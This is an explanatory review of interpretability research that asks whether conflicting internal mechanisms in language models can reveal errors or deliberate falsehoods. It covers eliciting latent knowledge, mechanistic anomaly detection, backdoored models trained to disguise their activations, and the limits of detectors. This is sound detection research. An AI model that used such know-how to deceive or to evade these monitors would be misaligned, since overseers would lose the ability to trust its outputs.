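# Conflict between internal mechanisms as evidence of error or concealment in language models

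## How a language model builds an answer and how researchers read it

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, it scores every possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Users see only the chosen words, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute, can also examine the computation that produced them. They have looked for disagreement between parts of a network that push towards different answers to the same question. If such disagreement tended to accompany invented facts, flattery or deliberate falsehoods, it could serve as a warning sign. Judging whether it does requires some knowledge of how a model produces an answer and how researchers study that process.

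Consider the prompt "iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The next word could be "Apple", which the model learned in training, or "Google", which the prompt has just stated. The model holds both candidates, and it has to output one. (The example comes from Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), who built the experiments of *Competition of Mechanisms* on prompts of this shape.)

### From prompt to probabilities

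The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Colosseum" takes four of them in Llama-3.1-70B, according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, which presents a tool for showing non-experts the inside of a model. Each token becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2 and 4,096 in the larger Pythia-6.9B. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, 12 in the first model and 32 in the second. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream, and every layer changes it in the same way, by adding to it:

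x_l = x_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

Here x_l is the vector after layer l, a_l is what the layer's attention heads add, and m_l is what its MLP (short for multilayer perceptron) adds. Nothing in this formula erases anything. A late layer can cancel what an early layer wrote only by adding the opposite. Written out over all L layers, the final vector is the starting vector plus every contribution along the way:

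x_L = x_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this additive form as central because it lets researchers split a computation into what each component contributes.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" from that position and every earlier one, but not from later ones. It turns the matches into weights that sum to one, then uses them to add a weighted mix of what it reads from those positions. A layer has several heads (12 in small GPT-2), and their outputs add up to a_l.

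The MLP processes each position separately. It expands the vector at that position into a much wider space, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates how this could store a fact with a simple example in which one unit responds to "Golden Gate Bridge", another writes "in San Francisco", and a single large weight connects the two. Real models are rarely this simple, and many of their neurons respond to several concepts with no obvious connection.

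After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by its output matrix (the "unembedding"), which has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 in GPT-2. The result is a score for each token, its logit z. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only differences between logits matter. If "Google" stands two points above "Apple", it is about 7.4 times as likely; at five points, about 148 times.

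Because the final vector is a sum, the logit of "Apple" is also a sum, with one term for each head and each MLP. (This ignores a normalisation step, which for a fixed input mostly rescales all the terms together.) Researchers can therefore calculate how much any component added to the logits of "Apple" and "Google". The output probabilities don't show these contributions. "Apple" could have a probability of 1% because no component supported it, or because several components supported it strongly but others outweighed them.

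### Recalling a fact and copying one

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) give the standard account of how "Apple" gets its support. They gave GPT-2 (the 1.5-billion-parameter version) and GPT-J prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". For each model, they kept about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, then blocked parts of its computation to see how its predictions changed. They identified three steps in how the models recall a fact.

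In the early layers, MLPs add information associated with the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. For "Iron Man", decoding this vector in GPT-2 gives tokens such as "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 top-scoring tokens at this position were words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Zeroing the output of the early MLPs cut that share by about 88%, while zeroing attention output cut it by less than 30%. Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last position of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector and write it to the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

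When Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. The final answer was the top token of at least one attention update in 68% of prompts, and of at least one MLP update in 31%. Attention therefore does most of the extracting, but some of it happens elsewhere. The study kept only prompts that the models got right, so its results don't show what the same components do when the answer is wrong.

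Later work suggests that "MLPs store facts and attention moves them" is best taken as a rule of thumb. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes recall as the sum of several separate contributions. Some heads read mainly from the subject, some from the relation, and some from both, while MLPs boost many plausible attributes at once. Some heads also mistakenly extract attributes other than the one requested. The roles of attention and MLPs also vary by model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models and confirmed the early-MLP pattern in the GPT family, with similar results for Llama. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen, early attention layers contributed more than MLPs. The four models presented in detail have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so these results can't be assumed to apply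 to the largest systems.

A simpler mechanism supports "Google". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes attention heads that complete repeated patterns. If the text contains [A][B] and later [A] again, they raise the logit of [B]. This takes two heads in different layers. In the iPhone prompt, a head in an earlier layer copies information about the previous token into each position, so the position of "Google" now contains information about the "by" before it. At the second "by", an induction head in a later layer uses that information to attend to the position of "Google" and raises the logit of "Google". One layer would not be enough because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, the positions of "Google" and the second "by" start out with no information in common.

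Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated strings of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output must increase the logit of the token it attends to. The definition does not refer to truth or meaning, so a head that raises the logit of "Google" after a false sentence would also raise the logit of "Apple" after a true one.

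It is less certain how much large models depend on such heads to use their prompts. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models and ran more than 50,000 ablations. They call their evidence strong and causal for small models built from attention alone, but mostly correlational for large ones. Models also seem to have a second way of copying. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy the meaning of a whole word, alongside the ones that copy token by token. When they disabled the 32 strongest token-copying heads in Llama-2-7b and asked the model to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead.

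### The reading tools

A language model normally applies its output matrix only after the last layer. The *logit lens* applies the same matrix, with the final normalisation, after every layer, and ranks the possible next tokens as if the model had to answer at that layer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model reading A B C A B, where the lens might show C entering the top 20 at layer 6 and rising to first place by the last layer.

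The matrix is designed for vectors in the last layer's format, and earlier layers may use a different one. A token that looks absent in an early layer may be there in a form the lens cannot decode. Even a clear reading shows only what someone could recover from the vector, and later layers may never use that information. Researchers still use the plain lens despite these limits. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) relies on it while acknowledging that it is brittle for some models.

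The *tuned lens* is meant to fix the format problem. For each layer, researchers train a small linear translation that brings the intermediate vector as close as possible to what the last layer would predict, then apply the output matrix. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) introduced the method and gives an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which the tuned lens produces interpretable results before layer 21 but the plain lens does not. Because the translation is trained to match the model's final output, it is less suited to finding an intermediate answer that the model later dropped. Barez and colleagues warn that it can obscure intermediate steps and make early layers resemble the final answer, and they cite evidence that it misses such steps more than the plain lens does. They also describe a newer, related method, the Jacobian lens of 2026, which estimates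 how the vector at a given layer tends to influence later output and is most informative in the middle layers.

A *probe* is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true. Unlike a lens, it can detect properties that no single token expresses. If it succeeds on new examples, the information is in the vectors. Both Barez and colleagues and a second survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), stress that this does not show that the model uses the information. The information may be left over from earlier processing, or the probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with the property in the training examples. Nor does a probe's failure prove that the information is absent, since a more flexible probe might have succeeded.

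One standard check is to train a second probe of the same kind on random labels. If it scores nearly as well, the first probe's score reflects the power of the classifier and is little evidence about the model. Another is to remove the direction the first probe found and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues do not count probing without such a causal test as mechanistic interpretability, though they accept it as a detector and a source of hypotheses.

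*Ablation* is a blunt way to test whether a component causes a behavior. Researchers switch the component off, by setting its output to zero or to its average over ordinary text, and see what the model does worse. A good ablation has a control. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), zeroing the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on a pattern-learning task and badly hurt the performance of a model with 3 billion, while zeroing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect. An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret. Models often have several routes to the same output, so a component can matter in normal operation and still seem dispensable because another compensates when it is switched off.

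*Activation patching* is a more specific test that replaces a component's value with one from a different run. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". Researchers run the first prompt and save the vector at one layer and position, then run the second prompt with the saved vector in place of its own. If the answer shifts to "Paris", the vector carried enough information to produce that answer in the new context. If nothing changes, the relevant information was somewhere else. Researchers repeat this over many layers, positions and prompt pairs, and what they can find depends on which pairs they choose.

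Different causal tests can also disagree. Choe and colleagues added noise to the subject of a prompt, then restored the clean output of one module at a time. In Qwen models, restoring early attention helped substantially to recover the right answer, but removing early attention from an otherwise restored run barely reduced the effect. They concluded that the removal had not fully suppressed attention's influence. They then zeroed five layers at once, and the results again pointed to attention. They may well be right, but a single patching result is not enough to establish where a model stores a fact.

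Probes and patches need a researcher who already knows what to look for. *Sparse autoencoders* do not. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vector h as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns h into a list of coefficients z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder D turns these back into a vector. In the basic version, training minimises

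‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises using many directions, and λ sets the balance between them. The resulting directions are called features, and many respond to something a person can name. Researchers name a feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most.

Barez and colleagues give several reasons not to treat features as the model's own vocabulary. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start often recovers fewer than half of the same features. A general feature can also fail to activate because a narrower one covers part of the same concept. For example, a feature for "starts with S" may not activate on "short" if "short" has its own feature. An inactive feature therefore does not prove that the concept is absent, which limits the use of features for detection. If the concept is known in advance, a simple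 probe often detects it better.

A detector built with any of these tools can be graded by its *AUC* ("area under the curve", sometimes written AUROC), which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a random positive case (say, a false answer) than to a random negative one (a true answer). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUC does not depend on the threshold for flagging an answer, so it is useful for comparing methods, but it also does not reflect how rare the positive cases are. A detector with an AUC of about 0.93 might catch 80% of false answers while flagging 10% of true ones. If 10 of 1,000 answers were false, it would flag 8 of them along with 99 true answers.

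## What internal conflict means and what it could show

For the iPhone prompt, a researcher could calculate how much each part of the model adds to the logit of "Google" minus the logit of "Apple". In this example, the numbers are invented. Heads that copy from the prompt contribute +12, and components that recall the stored fact contribute −9. Another head, which lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared in the text, contributes −2. The total is +1. If "Google" and "Apple" are the only two options, this gives "Google" a probability of e/(1 + e), or about 73%.

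A model in which a single component added +1, with nothing opposing it, would also give "Google" 73%. The two outputs are identical, but only the first model is in *internal conflict*, meaning that mechanisms active on the same input push towards incompatible answers. A mechanism here is a set of components that together push the output towards a particular answer. The tokens "Rome" and "Italy" compete to follow "The Colosseum is in", but both are true, so this competition isn't a conflict about where the Colosseum is.

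A simple index captures the difference. If c_i is the contribution of component i to the logit difference, then

conflict = 1 − |Σ c_i| / Σ |c_i|

The contested case scores 1 − 1/23, or 0.96. The unopposed case scores 1 − 1/1, which is 0.

The index depends heavily on how the researcher divides up the model. If the copying heads are grouped with the recall components, the contributions become +3 and −2, and the score is 0.8. If the whole model is treated as one component, the score is 0. A finer division might show that the +12 comes from one head at +20 and another at −8, which raises the score to 0.97. Dividing the model more finely can never lower the index, because the total stays the same and the sum of absolute values cannot decrease. Two scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same division.

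A high score may also be unremarkable. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. If each of these 156 components pushed by one unit in a random direction, most of the pushes would cancel and the index would average about 0.94. A researcher who finds 0.96 on a suspicious answer needs to know what the same model scores on ordinary answers.

Components do not keep fixed roles either. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which heads that favoured the prompt and heads that favoured memory switched roles after slight changes in the degree of conflict. In the same experiments, the combined effect of several interventions did not always equal the sum of their separate effects. The components' contributions on a given prompt still sum to the logit difference, but they may not predict the effect of switching a head off.

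### Uncertainty and mismatch

Uncertainty is a property of the output: the model spreads its probability over several answers. It can occur with or without conflict. Contributions of +30 and −20 give a conflict score of 0.8 and a lead of ten points, so the model is more than 99.99% certain after a large internal contest. Contributions of +0.03 and −0.02 give the same score, but the model is close to 50:50 and nothing in it pushes hard either way. (This is a good reason to report the sum of absolute values next to the index.)

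Some indirect evidence suggests that a model's uncertainty is a poor guide to how a conflict will be resolved. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites a study of whether models resist text that contradicts what they learned. Resistance had essentially no correlation (0.003) with semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies over repeated samples. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) asked models to rate 12 health claims on a seven-point scale, then challenged each rating with counter-evidence. The supposed source ranged from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and the evidence from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. In the two models whose probabilities they could read, two entropy-based measures had correlations of 0.04 to 0.19 with how far the rating moved relative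 to the strength of the challenge. Even the best measure therefore accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Neither study measured the contributions of the models' internal components. Conflict and uncertainty may still often occur together, since a conflict between closely matched mechanisms leaves the output uncertain.

Qi and Lerman describe a model's response to being contradicted as "cognitive dissonance". They point out that *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) uses the phrase for something else, a mismatch between the answer a probe reads from the model's hidden states and the answer the model gives. This mismatch isn't internal conflict either, because a probe can read information that the model never uses, so there may be no mechanism in the model that promotes the probe's answer. Mechanisms can also conflict strongly when the model's final answer agrees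 with the probe's.

Liu and colleagues sort the mismatches in which probes do better than the model into three kinds. In "confabulation", the model is confidently wrong while the probe is unsure. In "heterogeneity", the probe and the model are each better on different questions. In "deception", a term kept from earlier work, the probe is confidently right and the model confidently wrong. They stress that this pattern is necessary but not sufficient for saying one thing while believing another. In GPT2-XL and GPT-J, most mismatches came when the probe or the model was uncertain. Confident "deception" mismatches were numerous in only one of three question sets, and there the probes also made many errors. These are old, small models, and the study used one prompt format per experiment, so the proportions may not carry over to current systems. The categories still apply, and they are a reason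 not to treat every mismatch as a suppressed truth.

### Conflicts between sources of knowledge

In the iPhone example, the internal conflict has an obvious external cause, because the prompt contradicts a fact the model learned. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey, divide such knowledge conflicts into three types:

- **Context against memory.** The prompt contradicts parametric knowledge, the facts stored in the model's weights. The prompt may contain misinformation, or the world may have changed since training.
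- **Within context.** Parts of the prompt contradict one another, for example two retrieved web pages.
- **Within memory.** The model gives different answers to differently worded versions of the same question. Inconsistent training data can cause this, and so can later attempts to edit a stored fact.

*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) still uses this division to classify a newer problem, in which an AI agent's saved memories contradict its written procedures. This is a conflict within context, despite the word "memories", because the model receives both texts through the prompt.

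Research has covered the three types unevenly. Of the eleven datasets that Xu and colleagues list, five test context against memory, five test conflicts within context, and one tests conflicts within memory. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) identifies only two notable studies of conflict within memory, one of which found that models are more uncertain about disputable facts than about settled ones. The lack of research on conflict within memory matters for detecting hallucinations, because when a model invents an answer to a plain question, the prompt contains no false statement that could explain the error.

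A false statement in the prompt doesn't guarantee a conflict inside the model, because the model may not know the fact that the statement contradicts. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models false statements followed by questions about the same facts. Some of the smaller models almost never gave the true author of a book. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the authors even when the false statement was removed, so their failures don't show that they deferred to the prompt over stored knowledge. Most models with at least 1.4 billion parameters did know capitals and official languages, so false statements about those facts conflicted with what they had stored.

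Even when two mechanisms really do conflict, either may be the right one for the model to follow. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of football's men's world champions, who were Argentina until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. For a model trained before then, the prompt should override memory. If the prompt contains a planted falsehood, memory should override the prompt. Sometimes the user decides which source the model should follow. Jeripity Venkata showed five recent commercial and open models a document with a sentence that contradicted their knowledge. The models followed the document nearly every time when told to rely only on it, but in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge.

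### From conflict to fault

So why would anyone expect conflict to reveal errors or concealment? The argument has four premises:

1. The model represents the right answer.
2. Another mechanism overrides it.
3. The override leaves a trace that researchers can measure.
4. The trace is rare when the model answers correctly and honestly.

Each claim could fail separately. To test the claim that the model represents the truth, a researcher can ask the question in several wordings, without any misleading context. If the model never answers correctly and a well-controlled probe finds nothing, the model probably had no representation of the truth to override. A positive result is harder to interpret. *Two challenges for ELK* points out that it is difficult to tell a system's beliefs apart from its other representations. If a probe can decode "Apple" from a vector, that vector might encode what the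 model treats as true or what most people would say.

The claim that one mechanism overrides another is causal, so it needs a causal test. If researchers switch off the component suspected of the override and the false answer remains, either that component was not responsible or another is compensating for it. If the false answer persists after every plausible candidate is removed, it becomes doubtful that an override occurred. There may be no override even when a probe can read the truth from the model's internal states, since the probe and the model may simply be accurate on different questions, which Liu and colleagues call "heterogeneity".

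Testing whether a model leaves an internal trace when it overrides what it knows requires comparing its wrong answers with those from a model that doesn't know the right answer. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) builds an experiment around this comparison. The wrong answers should be the same in both groups and the prompts should be equally long, or the measurement may pick up those differences instead. If the two groups then look alike internally, the override leaves no trace that this measurement can use.

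The most doubtful premise is that the trace is rare in good answers. It can be tested by measuring the same quantity on a large set of correct, honest answers and seeing how often it is high. There are reasons to expect that it often will be. *Summing Up the Facts* found that even ordinary recall adds support for wrong answers along with the right one. A model that correctly reports Spain's victory from a news article has to override its remembered answer, Argentina, and a model connected to a search engine may do this often. The premise could still hold in a narrower form if bad answers came with a particular kind of conflict, rather than more of it.

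### Four cases a detector would meet

For a single answer, the argument leaves four possibilities. The table gives what each one predicts.

| Case | Does the model have the right answer? | Expected conflict | Expected result of switching off the winning mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer after a contest | Yes, and it wins | High | The answer becomes wrong |
| Error without knowledge | No | Low, or high between wrong guesses | A different guess |
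| Error despite knowledge | Yes, but it loses | High | The right answer returns |
| Deliberate false answer | Yes | High if the truth competes for the output; otherwise possibly low | The right answer returns |

The conflict score can be the same for a correct answer produced despite internal conflict and an error made despite the model having the relevant knowledge. Swapping the signs of all the contributions in the opening example makes "Apple" win by one point but leaves the index at 0.96. A detector would need information about which side was right to distinguish the two cases, and that information would make the index almost unnecessary.

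A conflict score can also be high when the model has no stored answer. The model may still have several weak associations, each pushing towards a different guess. These pushes can largely cancel out, which produces a high score even though no mechanism favours the truth.

A false answer is deliberate when the model has the true answer but its instructions, training or goals favour the false one. Researchers can distinguish deliberate falsehoods from other errors the model makes despite having the true answer by keeping the question fixed and changing the instruction or incentive. A deliberate falsehood should appear and disappear with that change. It is less clear whether it should also involve internal conflict. When a model plays a liar in a story, signals for the true and false answers might compete until the false one prevails. But the model might instead use the true answer as an input,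 identifying it in order to choose a different one. The true answer would then be present in the hidden states without ever being promoted as the output, and a measure based on opposing contributions could miss it completely.

### How often a flag would be right

When bad answers are rare, false alarms can swamp the correct flags, as in the earlier AUC example. Suppose a conflict detector flags 90% of bad answers and only 10% of good ones, and 1% of answers are bad. Out of 10,000 answers, it flags 90 of the 100 bad ones and 990 of the 9,900 good ones, so 90 of its 1,080 flags are right, or about 8%. In general, with a hit rate h, a false-alarm rate f and a share b of bad answers,

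share of flags that are right = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

If a detector flagged internal conflict in 90% of bad answers and 10% of good ones, half of its flags would be right when 10% of the answers were bad. If only 1% were bad, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of its flags to be right. If ordinary conflicts between mechanisms set it off on a third of good answers, fewer than 3% of its flags would be right at that 1% rate.

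A flag that is right only 8% of the time can still be useful. Someone who checks the 1,080 flagged answers will find 90 of the 100 bad ones, with about a ninth of the work of checking all 10,000. But the same flag would be a poor basis for accusing a model of lying. The premise that bad answers are rare matters so much because it makes the value of a flag depend on how often the detector flags good answers.

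### Eliciting latent knowledge

Much of the interest in reading the truth from a model's internals comes from a thought experiment. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted picture looks best. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it while someone tampers with the camera so that the picture looks just as good.

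According to the report, the predictor must in some sense "know" about the tampering, since otherwise it could not predict what the camera would show afterwards. The problem is how to extract this latent knowledge. An obvious approach is to train a second component, the "reporter", to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using the predictor's internal state, but people can supply the training answers only for situations they understand.

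Two very different reporters would do equally well on that training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's model of events into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the simulator does better because it reproduces them. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

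The same ambiguity applies to a truth probe for a language model. If researchers train it on statements whose truth they can check, it may learn to detect what people believe, and they could not tell this from its training score. The premise that the model represents the truth is therefore hardest to test on questions whose answers researchers can't check, which is where a detector would be most useful.

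### Detecting unusual reasons

In 2022, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed a way around this, which is to ask whether the model produced its output for the normal reason rather than what the model believes. Researchers would first collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault, then find an explanation of how the model predicts that picture. When a new input also leads to a picture of a safe diamond, they would check whether the old explanation still accounts for it. If someone has swapped the diamond for a fake, the predicted picture is the same but the computation behind it should be different.

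Let f(x) be a number that summarises the model's behaviour on input x, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. Across a trusted set of inputs, f varies around an average, E[f], for reasons that an explanation can capture. The question for a new input x* is how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] those same reasons explain. This differs from ordinary outlier detection because the model can process a strange input in the normal way, or use a new mechanism on an input that looks ordinary.

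If the diamond was really there in every trusted case, "for the usual reason" comes to mean "because the diamond is there". The method therefore doesn't require anyone to locate the part of the model that represents the diamond or translate it into human terms. ARC hoped that the method would also help with a model that answers honestly in training and strategically after release. Both behaviours might use the same parts of the model, but its answers would vary with its beliefs on the trusted set and with its strategy after release.

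Under this approach, conflict that happens constantly on trusted inputs is part of the normal explanation and should not raise an alarm. A planted mechanism that produces a false answer without opposition would still count as an anomaly, even though it would score zero on the conflict index. The approach therefore doesn't depend on finding conflict, but anomalies must still be rare among good answers.

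ARC recognises that this requirement can fail. If nobody tried to rob the vault in any trusted case, a successful defence against a thief is also a new reason for the diamond to appear safe, and the detector may flag it as tampering. One suggested remedy is to use two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. A successful defence affects both readings by keeping the diamond safe, whereas a thief has to fake each reading separately. In principle, the detector could check whether the readings share a cause. ARC also acknowledged that it did not yet have an adequate definition of an "explanation".

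In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. They fitted detectors to the models' internal activity on easy questions with names from the first group, then tested them on hard questions with new names from both groups. Their best detector, which also had access to the unlabelled test data, averaged an AUC of 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. Results varied widely by task, and on Llama many detectors were close to chance outside arithmetic.

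The Llama detector did slightly better on questions where the correct method and the faulty rule gave the same answer (0.81) than where they differed (0.77). That fits the theory, since the reasons differ even when the answers agree, but the detector may also have been relying partly on the names. Johnston and colleagues had introduced larger sets of names because they suspected this, and detection then became harder on nearly every task. In related work, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* found that methods designed to track mechanisms did not consistently beat simpler ones that use only activations.

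*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a newer way to detect anomalous answers without reading activations, which an attacker can train to look normal. The method makes many small random changes to a model's weights and records how well each altered version reproduces the original answer and a set of trusted examples. If the altered versions get better and worse at both together, the answer and the examples probably depend on the same machinery; if not, the detector flags the answer. The reasoning is that a hidden behaviour has to rely on changes to the weights that leave normal behaviour intact, or ordinary testing would expose it. On language models with planted backdoors, which are behaviours set off by a trigger in the prompt, the method reached AUCs of at least 0.98, including on models trained to disguise their activations.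 Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose planted behaviours because, in their view, researchers can't yet reliably obtain models that reason deceptively in natural settings.

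## Experiments on attention heads: context against memory

When a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland, researchers know that "London" comes from the prompt and "Warsaw" from training. They can calculate which answer each attention head makes more likely, change a few heads, and see whether the model's answer changes. These experiments measure internal conflict quite directly. They also show how easily researchers can mistake a head that happens to make a false answer less likely for one that detects falsehood.

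### Turning single heads up and down

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested GPT-2 models and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 62,992 prompts. Each prompt gave a false capital for a country and then asked for the capital, as in "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The more often a country appeared in the training data, the more often a model gave its real capital. Models were less likely to give the false capital instead if it was common in the data, such as Beijing, than if it was obscure, such as Palikir. Larger models also relied more on memory.

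To find the components responsible, Yu and colleagues examined all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B on 200 prompts, half of which the model had answered from memory and half from the prompt. They multiplied each head's output by the model's output matrix and compared how much this added to each city's logit. From the heads that consistently favoured one side, they chose a "memory head" in layer 15 and an "in-context head" in layer 19. They then took each of these two heads and multiplied its value vectors, the content it passes on, by a constant.

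Without intervention, the model repeated the false city in 26% of prompts and gave the real capital in 43%. Turning the memory head down raised the share of false cities to 86% and cut the share of real capitals to 4%. Turning the same head up had much less effect, raising the share of real capitals only to about 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that MLPs may hold much of the stored knowledge, which would limit how much changing attention alone can strengthen it.

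Scaling the head down meant multiplying its contribution by −0.7, which reversed its usual effect rather than removing it. The experiment therefore shows that one head can steer the answer, but it probably overstates how much that head normally influences it.

The memory head was also specialised. Yu and colleagues decomposed its weights to see which tokens it promotes most strongly, and many were geographical. When they applied the same edits to CounterFact, a dataset of true and false statements about many subjects, the model gave fewer answers of both kinds. They concluded that the heads promote knowledge of a particular domain rather than a general notion of truth.

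### How the false word wins in GPT-2

Ortu and colleagues used a broader set of facts. They drew 10,000 prompts from CounterFact for GPT-2 small and another 10,000 for Pythia-6.9B, each in the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Both candidate answers had to be single tokens, which let them trace each one through the network. For every component they calculated Δ, its contribution to the logit of "Google" minus its contribution to the logit of "Apple". A positive Δ means the component favours the false answer over the true one.

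They began with the logit lens. In GPT-2's early layers, "Apple" is easiest to read at the position of "iPhone", and "Google" at its own position. At the last position, where the model makes its prediction, both logits start below 1 and climb steadily to around 15, but "Google" climbs faster. It pulls ahead after the fifth layer and usually stays ahead, and the false word finishes ahead of the true one in 96% of prompts.

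Attention accounts for more of this lead than the MLPs do. Δ is close to zero in the first five layers, then mostly positive until the last attention block, where it averages about −0.8. A few heads produce most of these effects. Two heads in layer 9 supply 65% of that layer's push towards the false word. L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, both counted from zero) and L11H10 supply 33% and 37% of the push against it from all heads in the network.

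These two heads attend mainly to "Google", whereas heads recalling who makes the iPhone would be expected to attend to "iPhone". They lower the logit of "Google" by 1.13 and 1.05, more than any other heads do, and they support "Apple" less than the average for their layers. Their negative Δ therefore comes from suppressing "Google" rather than from promoting "Apple".

Ortu and colleagues confirmed with two interventions that the heads affect the model's answers. When they switched both heads off, the share of true answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. When they instead multiplied each head's attention from the last position to the false word by five, the share rose to about 50%. This changed two of the 33,264 attention values that GPT-2 computes for a prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share of true answers from 30% to about 50%.

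L10H7 and L11H10 may lower "Google" because it is false or because it is copied from the prompt. The prompts cannot distinguish these explanations, because the word available for copying is false in every one of them.

### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, had already studied L10H7 on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers of GPT-2 predict "love" because that word has just appeared. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The head also lowers the logit of "Adobe" in a sentence about Adobe users who picked easy-to-guess passwords, where the next word should be "passwords", and neither example involves a false statement.

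McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression, and it has three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that is already in the text.
2. The head attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. The head lowers the token's logit.

The head's weights support this description. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues gave the head a vector that predicts a particular token, it attended to that token more than to any other for 95.7% of the vocabulary.

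To find out how much of the head's work copy suppression explains, they removed everything else it does and measured how far the model's output changed. Their score is

effect explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed

Here D is the average KL divergence between the model's normal output and its output after an edit. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. D_kept is the divergence when only copy suppression remains, and D_removed is the divergence when the head's output to the final logits is replaced by its average. On text resembling GPT-2's training data, the score was 76.9%, so most of what L10H7 contributes is copy suppression, though McDougall and colleagues don't explain exactly when it activates or how strongly.

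L10H7 reacts to tokens that earlier layers already predict, so a large negative contribution from this head to "Google" is a sign that those layers were strongly predicting "Google". It need not reflect any information about Apple.

One possible explanation for why training produces a head like this is that it improves calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A model's training loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If only two tokens are possible, raising the favourite from 90% to 99% reduces the loss by 0.095 when the favourite is right, but increases it by 2.3 when the other token is right. The extra confidence therefore lowers the average loss only if the favourite is right more than about 96% of the time. A head that restrains confident copying can thus reduce the loss without any access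 to the facts.

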